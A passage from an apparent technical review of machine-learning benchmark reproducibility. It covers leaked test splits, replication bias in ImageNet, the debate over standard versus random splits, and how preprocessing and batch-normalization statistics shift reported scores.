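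The reader also made a more basic objection. A better harness might add 15 points to both the starting model and the trained one, which would leave the reported gain intact. Scoring both sets of weights with the same procedure on the same items would show whether it does. The critics agreed, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained checkpoints had not been released, so outsiders could not run this test. They asked authors to publish the model's output on every item instead. The reader concluded, it seems correctly, that the seven papers give too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions, which is a weaker claim than saying the conclusions are false.

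### A benchmark that lost track of its split

In the MATH dispute, people could at least find out which items each paper had used. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examines a small benchmark, as it stood in July 2026, whose release doesn't include that information. The benchmark compared five families of AI models on writing chest X-ray reports. It was meant to use 30 frontal X-ray studies from the official test set of MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection open only to approved researchers.

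The program that picked the studies accepted validation items as well as test items, and the manifest (the saved list of chosen items) did not record which split each study came from. Readers therefore cannot tell from the release how many of the 30 were validation items, which developers may use for tuning. Someone with approved access to MIMIC-CXR might still be able to match the studies to the official split.

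The rest of the cohort also differed from its description. The 30 studies came from 28 patients, two of whom contributed two each. One study was a side view and four had no recorded view, so five did not meet the stated requirement.

The analysis then compared different items with each other. The benchmark checked 14 labels on each of the 30 studies, or 420 study-label pairs, under ten combinations of model and prompt. The original program deleted missing answers separately for each combination, then cut every combination's list to the length of the shortest, 383. If one list lacks the second pair, its second entry is the third pair, and every later entry is misaligned too. Kozłowski instead matched the entries by study and label, which left 369 complete pairs. The statistic that tests for any difference among the ten combinations rose from 154.73 to 182.29.

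The class mix also affected the results. The benchmark pooled "No Finding", which means that the X-ray looks normal, with 13 labels that mean the opposite. "No Finding" supplied 10 of the 38 positive cases. When Kozłowski removed it, the other of the two prompts appeared better for one model family.

Kozłowski withdrew the benchmark's performance claims, partly because of other faults, such as one model receiving the same prompt under two names. 330 usable pairs remained, but Kozłowski declined to publish a new ranking from them because the exclusions came after the defects were known. That was sensible, since a cleaned-up subset would have been another test set under the old name.

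### Public and private halves

Some benchmarks keep items secret so that developers can't train on them. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks that require a language model to use real online tools. They randomly split the tasks into public and private halves and ran 20 models on both. The difference between a model's public and private pass rates ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

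| Models from | Average lead on the public half |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points |
| Google | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | +4.8 points |
| Open-weight developers | +3.8 points |

Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half.

Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for further checks and warn against concluding that the other models had seen the public tasks in training. The arithmetic supports their caution. For a model that passes about 70% of tasks, scores on two random halves of 500 tasks each will often differ by 3 points, and occasionally by 6, through luck alone. All 20 models also faced the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly every model would show a gap in the same direction. The 3 to 5 points between OpenAI's average and the others are harder to explain this way, but they rest on a handful of models per company.

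The gap also affects anyone who tries to reproduce a score. The headline pass rates cover all 1,000 tasks, but outsiders have only the public 500. Because the halves are equal in size, a model's public score exceeds its overall score by half its gap. For the model with the 9.6-point gap, a correct reproduction by an outsider would score 4.8 points above the published result. An anchor check should therefore use the score on the public half.

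### New items for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built completely new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in a thousand. They followed the original procedures for building the datasets as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new test sets, using released checkpoints where available. For ImageNet they imitated the validation set, because most papers use it as the test set.

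They traced every CIFAR-10 picture to the search keyword that had originally found it, then drew 2,000 new pictures from the same source in the same keyword proportions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking barely moved. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. On ImageNet, AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. The top ImageNet model did drop to third place while the fourth rose to first, but they had started only 0.4 points apart and both scored 72.2% on the new photographs. A straight line predicted a model's new ImageNet accuracy well from its old one:

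$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

Recht and colleagues broke the drop into three possible causes. Let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and let $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ be its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of each kind. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The term $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$ is random sampling error. With 10,000 photographs it is rarely more than 1 point, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

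The term $A_S - A_D$ measures how far developers had tuned their models to the old test items. The newest models lost the least accuracy, but they came after the most tuning and should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause. The slope of the line relating new to old accuracy is above 1 (1.69 on CIFAR-10), so each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

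That leaves $A_D - A_{D'}$, a systematic difference between the two kinds of images. For CIFAR-10, some obvious candidates turned out to be small:

- About 8% of the original test pictures were near copies of training pictures, which models get almost perfectly right. Removing that stratum from a model with 93% accuracy leaves (93 − 8)/0.92 = 92.4%, a loss of 0.6 points.
- The new set had 8% ships instead of 10%. A version with exactly equal classes raised the weaker models by about 0.3 points and the best model not at all.
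- Nine graduate students labeled the hardest pictures from both sets, without knowing which set each came from, and on average did slightly better on the new ones.

For ImageNet, the researchers found a much larger effect in how they had chosen the photographs. They had shown each candidate to at least ten paid online workers and recorded the share who agreed that it showed the named object, which they called its selection frequency. They then drew three test sets from the same pool, using three different rules:

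| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution in the original ImageNet test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The results above are for the set that matches the original. All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from the same source, and researchers could reasonably call any of them a new ImageNet test set, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and models built to match it.

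### How much of the drop was an artefact

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why the matched set was harder than the original, though it was meant to be equally easy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognizable a photograph is. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, so a photograph from it that scored well probably did so partly by chance. An ImageNet photograph with the same score had already passed one round of filtering, so it was probably as clear as its score suggested.

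Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads every time, so their recorded results will match those of the rigged coins even though they are still fair.

A simplified model gives the size of the error. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet, $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ the distribution in the raw pool, and $n$ the number of workers per photograph. If both distributions have a certain standard shape, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the matched set follows

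$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

With ten workers and the paper's illustrative values of $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 4/14 (29%) of the mixture still looks like the unfiltered pool. The error disappears only as the number of workers becomes very large.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed all the new photographs and a sample of the original ones to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first measurement, the new ones had scored slightly higher (73% against 71%).

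They used these figures to reweight the new test set so that its distribution of selection frequencies matched the old one's. This alone cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But estimates from 40 workers are still noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remained. A standard bias correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

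The different setup for the 40 workers, who had to meet stricter requirements, is a possible weakness. But Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per photograph instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts. There is therefore a strong case that unequal difficulty caused much of the drop, though the exact figure of 3.6 is less certain because it depends on the statistical model.

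The correction also changed the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). This undermines the finding that gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one, which weakens the argument that developers had not overfitted to ImageNet. The correction does not change the ranking, because the corrected scores still fall along a straight line. A later paper, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), attributes part of the drop to photographs with several correct labels, such as a desk with a laptop on it, where the benchmark accepts only one. The share of such photographs is another dataset statistic that may differ between two test sets with the same name.

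### Whether rankings travel better than scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks and is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has built a general argument on results like these. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings carry over surprisingly well, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

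*ImageNot* (2024) is a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise made to be as different as possible. The main model designs of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on it as on ImageNet. However, the researchers trained or fine-tuned every model again on the new data, so the result supports claims about which designs learn better. It doesn't show that downloaded checkpoints will keep their order on a new test. The results of Recht and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

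The pattern has exceptions even for images. Researchers tried ImageNet designs on six practical datasets, including melanoma detection and camera-trap photographs of animals. They found that on four of the datasets, progress on ImageNet after an early network called VGG had brought little or no improvement.

Hardt is also more cautious about language models. Developers train them on huge, largely unrecorded collections of web text, so one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. Language benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest.

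Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that language benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways, even when they aim at similar skills. The researchers fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, which evens out differences in preparation and brings the rankings into closer agreement. The resulting rankings describe the fine-tuned models, not the released ones.

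## Training and test splits, and why a released model cannot be re-split

Newly collected test items, such as the ImageNet photographs of Recht and colleagues, are unlikely to have been in an older model's training data. Most re-evaluations instead take their test items from the same collection as the training data. The score then depends on which items the model trained on, and changing that after release requires retraining the model.

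### Standard, random and group-disjoint splits

A standard split is a single division of a dataset that everybody reuses. For example, researchers have long trained part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on) on sections 0 to 18 of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles and tested them on sections 22 to 24, a split that dates from a 2002 paper.

A random split assigns each item to the training or test set by chance, so teams that draw their own splits get different ones unless they share a list of the items in each set or run the same program with the same seed.

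A group-disjoint split places each group of related items entirely on one side, where a group might be all the scans of one patient, all the pictures of one scene or all the texts by one author. A random split scatters most groups across both sides. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in Capsule Vision 2024, a challenge for software that spots abnormalities in pictures from a swallowed camera. The organizers had split the pictures at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Most of the pictures came from one source, whose 41 videos all had frames on both sides. For a typical validation frame, the nearest training frame was the one next to it in the same video. No file from that source had an exact copy on the other side, so a search for duplicate files would have missed this overlap.

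### How quickly the unseen items run out

Suppose a team trains a model on a random 80% of 10,000 items and releases it. A re-evaluator who doesn't have the team's list draws a new random test set of 2,000. The new draw is independent of the original split, so the model will have trained on about 1,600 of the new test items. In general, the expected share of seen items in a new random test set equals the share of the dataset used for training, so re-splitting doesn't work for a released model.

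Comparing several models makes matters worse. If a second team trained its model on its own random 80%, an item has a 0.2 chance of being unseen by the first model and, independently, a 0.2 chance of being unseen by the second. It is unseen by both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For $k$ models and $N$ items, the expected number of items that none of the models trained on is

$$U_k = N \times 0.2^k.$$

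| Models, each with its own random 80/20 split | Items unseen by all of them, out of 10,000 | Margin of error on a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 2 | 400 | ±2.9 points |
| 3 | 80 | ±6.6 points |

These numbers are too high, because developers use validation items to choose among versions of a model, so those items aren't clean either. If each team uses 80% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, only about 100 items are clean for two models and 10 for three. The shortage is worse when teams split the data by group, such as by patient. With 100 patients and 20% of them held out for each model, two models share about four unseen patients, and three will often share none.

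The calculation assumes that the teams drew their splits independently. If they all used the same standard split, all 2,000 test items are unseen by every model, however many models there are.

### What the seen items do to a score

Test items that a model saw in training raise its score, as a larger share of easy items would. If a model trained on a share $s$ of the test items, and its accuracy is $a_{\text{seen}}$ on those and $a_{\text{new}}$ on the rest, its score overstates its accuracy on new items by $s \times (a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{new}})$. For example, a model that has seen 70% of the test items, and labels 98% of those and 70% of the others correctly, scores 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 70 = 89.6%, which is 19.6 points above its accuracy on new items. A rival that has seen none of the items and labels 80% of them correctly would appear almost 10 points worse, though it is 10 points better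 on new items.

The overstatement is small if few items overlap. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that 1.58% of ImageNet's validation images closely matched training images by its stricter measure and 1.78% by its looser one. Even if a model scored 30 points higher on those images, they would raise its overall score by only about half a point.

It is also small if the model gains little from having seen an item. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, compared a split that put identical items on both sides with one that did not. The leaking split overstated accuracy in all 24 comparisons of trained text models, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The researchers also scored a rule that always guesses the most common category. Because the rule ignores the text, it can't benefit from seeing an item twice, and its score barely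 changed between the splits. Scoring such a rule is a simple way to check that a gap between two splits comes from leakage rather than a change in the mix of categories.

A model can also have seen the test items during pre-training. Some recent forecasting models learn from many public datasets of measurements over time, such as electricity use. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that one benchmark accidentally included three datasets that some of these models had pre-trained on. On those datasets, these models had errors 47% to 184% lower than the best models that hadn't trained on them. (The percentages are presumably relative to the lower error, since an error can't fall by more than 100%.) On the datasets without this problem, the best pre-trained model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

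### Reused checkpoints in a power-line study

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made this mistake with their own checkpoints in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, then caught it. They were comparing how well two models judge the condition of power-line parts in drone photographs. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text, and ResNet-50, a much smaller network for images only. Each test item was a crop, a small picture of one part cut out of a photograph.

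To test whether the result depended on the split, the researchers divided the data again in several ways. For two of the new splits, they reused checkpoints from earlier training. An audit of where the checkpoints came from showed that they had already been trained on about 70% of the new test items. This is the share expected by chance, because the benchmark's original split had put 70% of the items into training.

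Qwen had appeared to be ahead on those two splits. Zhang and colleagues retrained both models on each split and scored them again. Each score below is the share of cases the model recognized, averaged over six conditions such as rust or a missing cap.

| Split | What training and test items may share | Qwen3-VL-8B | ResNet-50 | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By crop | Photographs and towers | 94.1% | 94.6% | −0.5 points |
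| By photograph | Towers | 92.3% | 96.7% | −4.4 points |
| By tower | Neither | 76.5% | 68.5% | +8.0 points |

Qwen's lead disappeared on both splits that had used the old checkpoints. Both models seem to have seen the items, so leakage that affects both sides of a comparison doesn't necessarily cancel out, because one model may benefit more from it.

After correction for three comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant, including the 8-point difference on the split by tower. That test set contained 13,574 crops but only nine towers. Zhang and colleagues then built another tower-disjoint split with 14 test towers and trained each model with three seeds. ResNet-50 scored higher than Qwen with two of the three seeds and averaged 95.1%, against Qwen's 90.9%. Both models did far better than on the nine towers, so a score from a group-disjoint split can depend heavily on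 which few groups are in the test set.

Group labels can be wrong, too. The original benchmark grouped crops by an identifier taken from their file names, and an automatic check confirmed that no identifier appeared in both the training and test sets. But crops from the same photograph could have different identifiers. As a result, 97.7% of the test items in one task and 99.6% in another came from the same photograph as a training item. Zhang and colleagues disclose this overlap as their main limitation and rely only on the tower-disjoint splits for claims about new material.

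Their checklist for fair comparisons would not have caught the reused checkpoints. It checks whether two models have the same test file, number of items, item identifiers, set of classes and number of seeds, and whether they were given the same extra information. Two models can pass every check even if one has trained on most of the test set. Finding this overlap requires comparing the test items with each checkpoint's own training list.

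### A split that changed by accident

Two releases of the same model can have different splits without their developer knowing. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compares versions 1.1 and 1.3 of Ru-Jev, a Russian-language model that chooses an answer from a list of options. Both versions trained on thirteen tasks. For many of these, the program that prepared the data shuffled the rows and set aside the first 10% for validation.

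All the tasks drew their random numbers from one shared sequence. For version 1.3, Beskorovainyi added alternative wordings of the answer options to some tasks, and choosing a wording at random used up extra numbers. Every later task therefore started at a different point in the sequence and got a different split, with no error or warning from the program.

For judging whether a sentence is acceptable Russian, 90.3% of the new validation rows had been in version 1.1's training data, and for a reasoning task, 89.4% had. Both are close to the 90% that a fresh random draw would give. Two other tasks had less overlap (47.2% and 21.6%), probably because the program used at most 30,000 rows per task and left many rows of the larger collections unused.

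Version 1.1 scored 0.909 on the new validation rows of the acceptability task and version 1.3 scored 0.647, which looked like a serious regression. But version 1.1 had trained on some of those rows, and on the rest it scored 0.650. Beskorovainyi later found that some rows in this task had wrong labels, so neither 0.647 nor 0.650 is a good measure of ability. The large gap still clearly came from the leaked rows. The program now derives each task's random numbers from the task's name, so a change to one task can't affect the others.

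For three tasks (review sentiment, review rating and toxicity), the same program also pooled all of the source's rows, including the official test set, before splitting them. Running either release on those official tests would therefore largely measure memorization of training data. Beskorovainyi reports no such scores, but someone who downloads the model and assumes it was not trained on the official test data could easily produce one.

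### Splitting by patient

Group-disjoint splits lower scores by widely varying amounts. *CTSCAN* (Ivchenko, 2026) studied software that outlines diseased tissue in chest CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices, and neighboring slices look very similar. The dataset had 10,423 slices from 89 cases, and the original program shuffled the slices before splitting them, so all 89 cases had slices in both the training and test sets.

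Ivchenko trained the same network under this split and under a patient-disjoint one, with three seeds each, and measured performance with the Dice score. This is twice the area where the software's outline and the correct outline overlap, divided by the sum of the areas inside the two outlines. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Network | Slices shuffled | Patient-disjoint |
|---|---|---|
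| FPN | 0.667 | 0.207 |
| U-Net | 0.710 | 0.247 |

Changes to the training procedure, such as showing the network rare tissue types more often, moved the scores by at most about 0.03, while the choice of split moved them by about 0.46.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the patient-disjoint test has only ten cases, and the three seeds changed the training but not the choice of cases. The two test sets also contain different slices, and one may be harder. But a drop of more than 60% in two different networks is hard to explain without leakage. Ivchenko had to retrain to measure the drop. A network released after training on the shuffled slices could not be tested fairly on this dataset, because its training data would include every patient.

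The effect can also be slight. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compared a random split of waste photographs with one that kept all photographs of the same object on the same side of the split. Three pre-trained models scored 100.0% on the random split and between 97.9% and 98.8% on unseen objects. The random split was more misleading about a network trained from scratch, which scored within 1.8 points of its pre-trained version on that split but was much further behind on unseen objects.

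Choi and colleagues trained models on the swallowed-camera pictures without the source whose videos crossed the split, but they warn against treating the resulting drop in score as a measure of leakage. Average accuracy over the ten classes fell from 82.5% to 61.2% on the full validation set, but rose by 1.4 points on validation pictures from the other sources. Removing the source also removed most of the training data and changed the mix of classes. Models trained on a random subset of about the same size scored 77.9% on the full validation set, so size alone doesn't explain the drop, but the drop still reflects both lost leakage and lost useful examples.

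### The debate over standard and random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, questioned whether one fixed split is enough to rank systems. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers, published between 2000 and 2018, that had each been reported as the best on the standard Wall Street Journal split. Three would not compile or run. They retrained the other six on the standard split and reproduced two of the published scores exactly and the other four closely. The ranking matched the published one, and every difference was statistically significant.

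They then drew twenty random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training, and trained every tagger again on each. They repeated this on OntoNotes, a version of much of the same text with new annotations. This table shows in how many of the twenty splits the second tagger was significantly better than the first:

| Taggers | Original annotations | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, then Collins | 20 | 20 |
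| Collins, then LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, then Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, then NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, then Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held up, but Stanford's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS on the standard split did not. On OntoNotes, Stanford did worse than LAPOS in fourteen of the twenty random splits. Gorman and Bedrick call this overfitting to the standard split, meaning that years of competing on the same test set had favored systems that happened to suit it, though an ordinary lucky result would look the same. Either way, a significance test on one test set doesn't show whether a lead would hold on a different split. Gorman and Bedrick recommended testing new systems on many random splits.

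Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, followed this up by estimating how likely two taggers are to be practically equivalent, meaning their per-word accuracy differs by less than about 0.2 percentage points. They split each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this twenty times, for 200 training runs per tagger per dataset and 2,400 in all. They estimated an 82% probability that LAPOS and Stanford are equivalent, and about an 80% probability that Flair, the newest tagger, beats NLP4J.

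Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also flatter models. They took seven language tasks, such as tagging, writing headlines and predicting emoji, and compared several kinds of split with new samples of similar text, such as articles from another news source or headlines from a later year. Some of their splits were deliberately hard: one put only the longest sentences in the test, and another picked a cluster of test sentences unlike the training sentences. Because the test sets differed, they reported how much of a random guesser's error each model removed:

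$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b},$$

where $p_s$ is the model's performance and $p_b$ is the guesser's. For detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, $r$ was 0.81 on random splits and 0.45 on new samples. On all seven tasks, the random splits made the model look better than the new samples did. Even the clustered splits were too optimistic on four of them.

Random splits could also rank models in the wrong order. Removing one component of a tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits, but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or deliberately difficult splits where independent sets are too expensive.

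Besides being unseen, the new samples come from other sources or later dates, and different people may have annotated them. So the gap combines any inflation of scores from random splits with the effect of different material. Søgaard and colleagues answer that users expect a model to cope with such text. This is a good reason to test on it, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the way the original data was split.

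Çöltekin's study of the UDPipe parsers, which analyze the grammar of sentences, appears to show the opposite. After reproducing the published scores on the standard splits, Çöltekin pooled the sentences of each of the 90 datasets, drew ten random splits and trained new parsers on each. The new scores differed from the published ones by 2.72 points on average and by 12.30 at most. The published score was lower than all ten new scores on 53 datasets and higher than all ten on only 4.

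Çöltekin concludes that the standard splits understate how good the parsers are, but the same results could also mean that random splits overstate it. Çöltekin shuffled individual sentences without regard to document boundaries, so sentences from one document could be in both the training and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick did the same and noticed slightly higher scores on their random splits. They give the example of "asbestos", a word concentrated in one article, which occurs fifteen times in that training article of the standard split and only once in the test set. Which estimate is better depends on the use. A test set of whole unseen documents is closer to the task of parsing new documents, and whole documents could be assigned to the splits at random.

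All the random re-splits in this debate required retraining. Çöltekin's experiments took more than ten months of processor time, and Gorman and Bedrick note that many researchers may lack the resources to train Flair repeatedly. Their recommendations suit claims about methods, but someone who has only the released checkpoint can't follow them. Running the downloadable UDPipe parsers on Çöltekin's random test sets would have tested them mostly on sentences from their own training data. Only one part of Søgaard and colleagues' design, testing on new samples, works for an existing checkpoint.

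### Fair tests without retraining

The simplest fair test uses the original split. If all the models in a comparison trained on the training portion of the same standard split, its test items are new to all of them. ÚFAL, the Charles University institute that maintains the UDPipe parsers, states in *UDPipe 1 Models* that it trained them on the datasets' original splits, so anyone can run them on the official test sentences.

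Official splits need checking too. COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, has had several, and *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* notes that the 2017 training set includes the 2014 validation images. A model trained on the 2017 set and tested on the 2014 validation set would therefore score very well because it had already seen the test images. In image harmonization, where software adjusts a pasted object to match its background, one dataset is described as having no original photograph on both sides of the split. *Only Means Only* (2026) found that the released lists don't match this description. Some photographs were used to make several composite pictures, and the lists put some of these in training and others in the test set. The composites are different files, so comparing file names or contents doesn't reveal the overlap.

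If the models were trained on different splits, re-evaluators can test them on the items that none of them trained on, provided that each developer published a list of its training items. Beskorovainyi did this after discovering the accidental re-split. Six tasks had kept their source's division into training and validation rows, which left 10,157 rows that neither version had trained on. Each version answered 8,120 of these correctly, including 840 that the other got wrong.

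The exact tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because one task supplies 84% of the rows, and on the five smaller ones version 1.3 ranges from 9 points behind version 1.1 to 6 points ahead. Both versions had also used validation rows to choose among checkpoints. Matching rows by input text alone can also mislead. When Beskorovainyi first did this, nine tasks qualified, and version 1.3 appeared to raise the toxicity score from 0.722 to 0.954. But version 1.1 was being tested with option wordings that only version 1.3 had trained on. With its own wording, version 1.1 scored 0.961.

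Re-evaluators can sometimes do this with only saved predictions. Choi and colleagues rescored 24 sets of predictions submitted to the capsule challenge, leaving out the source whose videos appeared on both sides of the split. The average combined score, the mean of two accuracy measures on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.050, and 19 of the 24 entries changed rank. Part of the fall came from the change in the mix of sources. When Choi and colleagues gave each source equal weight, the score fell by only 0.020.

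If too few shared items remain, evaluators need a new independent test set. This also works when nobody knows what the models trained on, as long as the items are newer than the models. Scores on the new test can't be compared with those on the old one, because the new items may be harder. The capsule challenge had a separate official test of 4,385 pictures, whose labels the organizers withheld until after the evaluation. Models trained on all the public training pictures averaged 82.5% on the public validation set and 28.0% on this test. Much of that gap may come from differences in the material rather than leakage, but anyone relying on the validation score would have badly overestimated how well the models do on pictures from elsewhere.

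A benchmark's makers can also prepare for leaks. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law, keeps 500 as a hidden test set and publishes 498 similar ones for validation. It holds back the remaining 672 to replace the test set if it leaks. For the 13 models tested so far, the validation and test scores differ by at most 0.16 points. If a new model does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

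## Dataset statistics and input preparation

A score can depend on statistics computed from a dataset, such as the average brightness of the training images, as well as on the choice of test items. These statistics can affect the model's input, its internal calculations, or the metric. Using the wrong ones usually produces a plausible score and no error message.

### Scaling the input

Many models train better when their inputs center on zero and have a standard spread. The software therefore subtracts a mean $m$ from each input value $x$ and divides by a standard deviation $s$:

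$$x' = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

Developers usually compute $m$ and $s$ from the training set, and the model needs the same two numbers every time it runs. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the training pictures have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel of brightness 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.4. An evaluator who doesn't have those numbers might compute new ones from a darker test set, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The same pixel then becomes 1.5, which the model would normally receive for a pixel of brightness 0.875. Published files don't always include the numbers, as Singh found with LeWorldModel.

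Subtracting a mean can also matter after the model has run. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) re-examined an earlier finding that networks with random weights resemble V1, the brain's primary visual cortex, more closely than trained networks do. The measure of resemblance is whether the pairs of pictures that produce the most different responses in the network also do so in the brain. Leutenegger reanalyzed the same 30 checkpoints, trained and untrained, using brain scans of eight people. The untrained network scored higher for all eight people when Leutenegger left the average response in both the brain data and the network's output. With the brain data normalized in the dataset's standard way, it scored higher in none of 28 analyses.

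### Resizing the test pictures

Most image classifiers take pictures of a fixed size, so the software first shrinks and crops each photograph. Small differences in this step typically change accuracy by tenths of a point. In the forum post *Unable to reproduce accuracies on ImageNet validation set*, a PyTorch user reported that the library's downloadable ResNet-50 scored 76.02%, against a published 76.130%, and its VGG16 scored 71.622%, against a published 71.592%. The user had already checked the scaling, fixed the random seed and switched the networks to evaluation mode.

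Out of 50,000 photographs, these gaps are about 55 photographs for ResNet-50 and 15 for VGG16. They are small and go in opposite directions, so a serious error is unlikely. The user had not found the cause, but different versions of the software that opens and resizes the photographs could easily change a few dozen borderline predictions.

A developer who was moving DINO, an image model from Facebook, to another software framework found a bigger gap and could explain most of it. In *Need help for reproducing linear eval results with published weights*, the developer reported 77.548%, against a published 78.162%. Both versions of the network gave identical outputs for the same random input, which left the image preparation as the main suspect. It contained two mistakes:

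- The original code shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels. The developer's code squashed every photograph into a 256-pixel square.
- The original code appeared to switch off antialiasing, the smoothing that prevents jagged edges when a picture shrinks. The library underneath ignored that setting and always smoothed.

With both fixed, the score rose to 78.02%. The developer attributed the remaining 0.14 points, about 70 photographs, to small differences in resizing.

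Before finding the mistakes, the developer had also tried bilinear interpolation, which calculates new pixels more simply than the bicubic method in the original code. This was the wrong method, but it gave 77.73%, which was closer to the published score, so someone choosing settings by trial and error might have kept it.

Small differences in image preparation can also change a score by a point or two. Shen and Li, in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, evaluated a released ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and matched its published score of 83.28% exactly. Two similar ways of preparing the images gave 82.17% and 81.31%.

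### Statistics stored inside the model

Many image networks repeat the scaling step between their layers. A batch-normalization layer takes an intermediate value $x$ and computes

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ is a variance (the square of a standard deviation) and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, which is the small group of examples that the network processes together. At test time there may be only one picture, so the layer uses stored values instead. Most software builds these up as running averages during training:

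$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and does the same for the variance. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a stored mean of 2.0 and a batch mean of 3.0 give a new stored mean of 2.1. If the stored variance is 4, the network turns an intermediate value of 3.0 into (3.0 − 2.1)/2 = 0.45 at test time. Suppose that someone recomputes the statistics with the finished network and gets a mean of 2.6 and the same variance. The same value now becomes 0.2, although no weight has changed.

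The running average can be out of date because it includes batches from earlier in training, when the network's weights were different. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, compared it with statistics that they recomputed from about 10,000 images with the weights fixed. They did this for several versions of ResNet-50 and measured the share of ImageNet validation photographs that each one labeled wrongly:

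| How ResNet-50 was trained | Error with running averages | Error with recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing over 32 images at a time | 23.7% | 23.5% |
| Normalizing over 2 images at a time | 35.5% | 32.0% |
| With very large training batches, after 30 of 100 passes through the data | 52.8% | 39.4% |

The choice hardly matters for a fully trained network with ordinary batches, but it matters much more for networks that normalized over very few images and for checkpoints saved partway through training.

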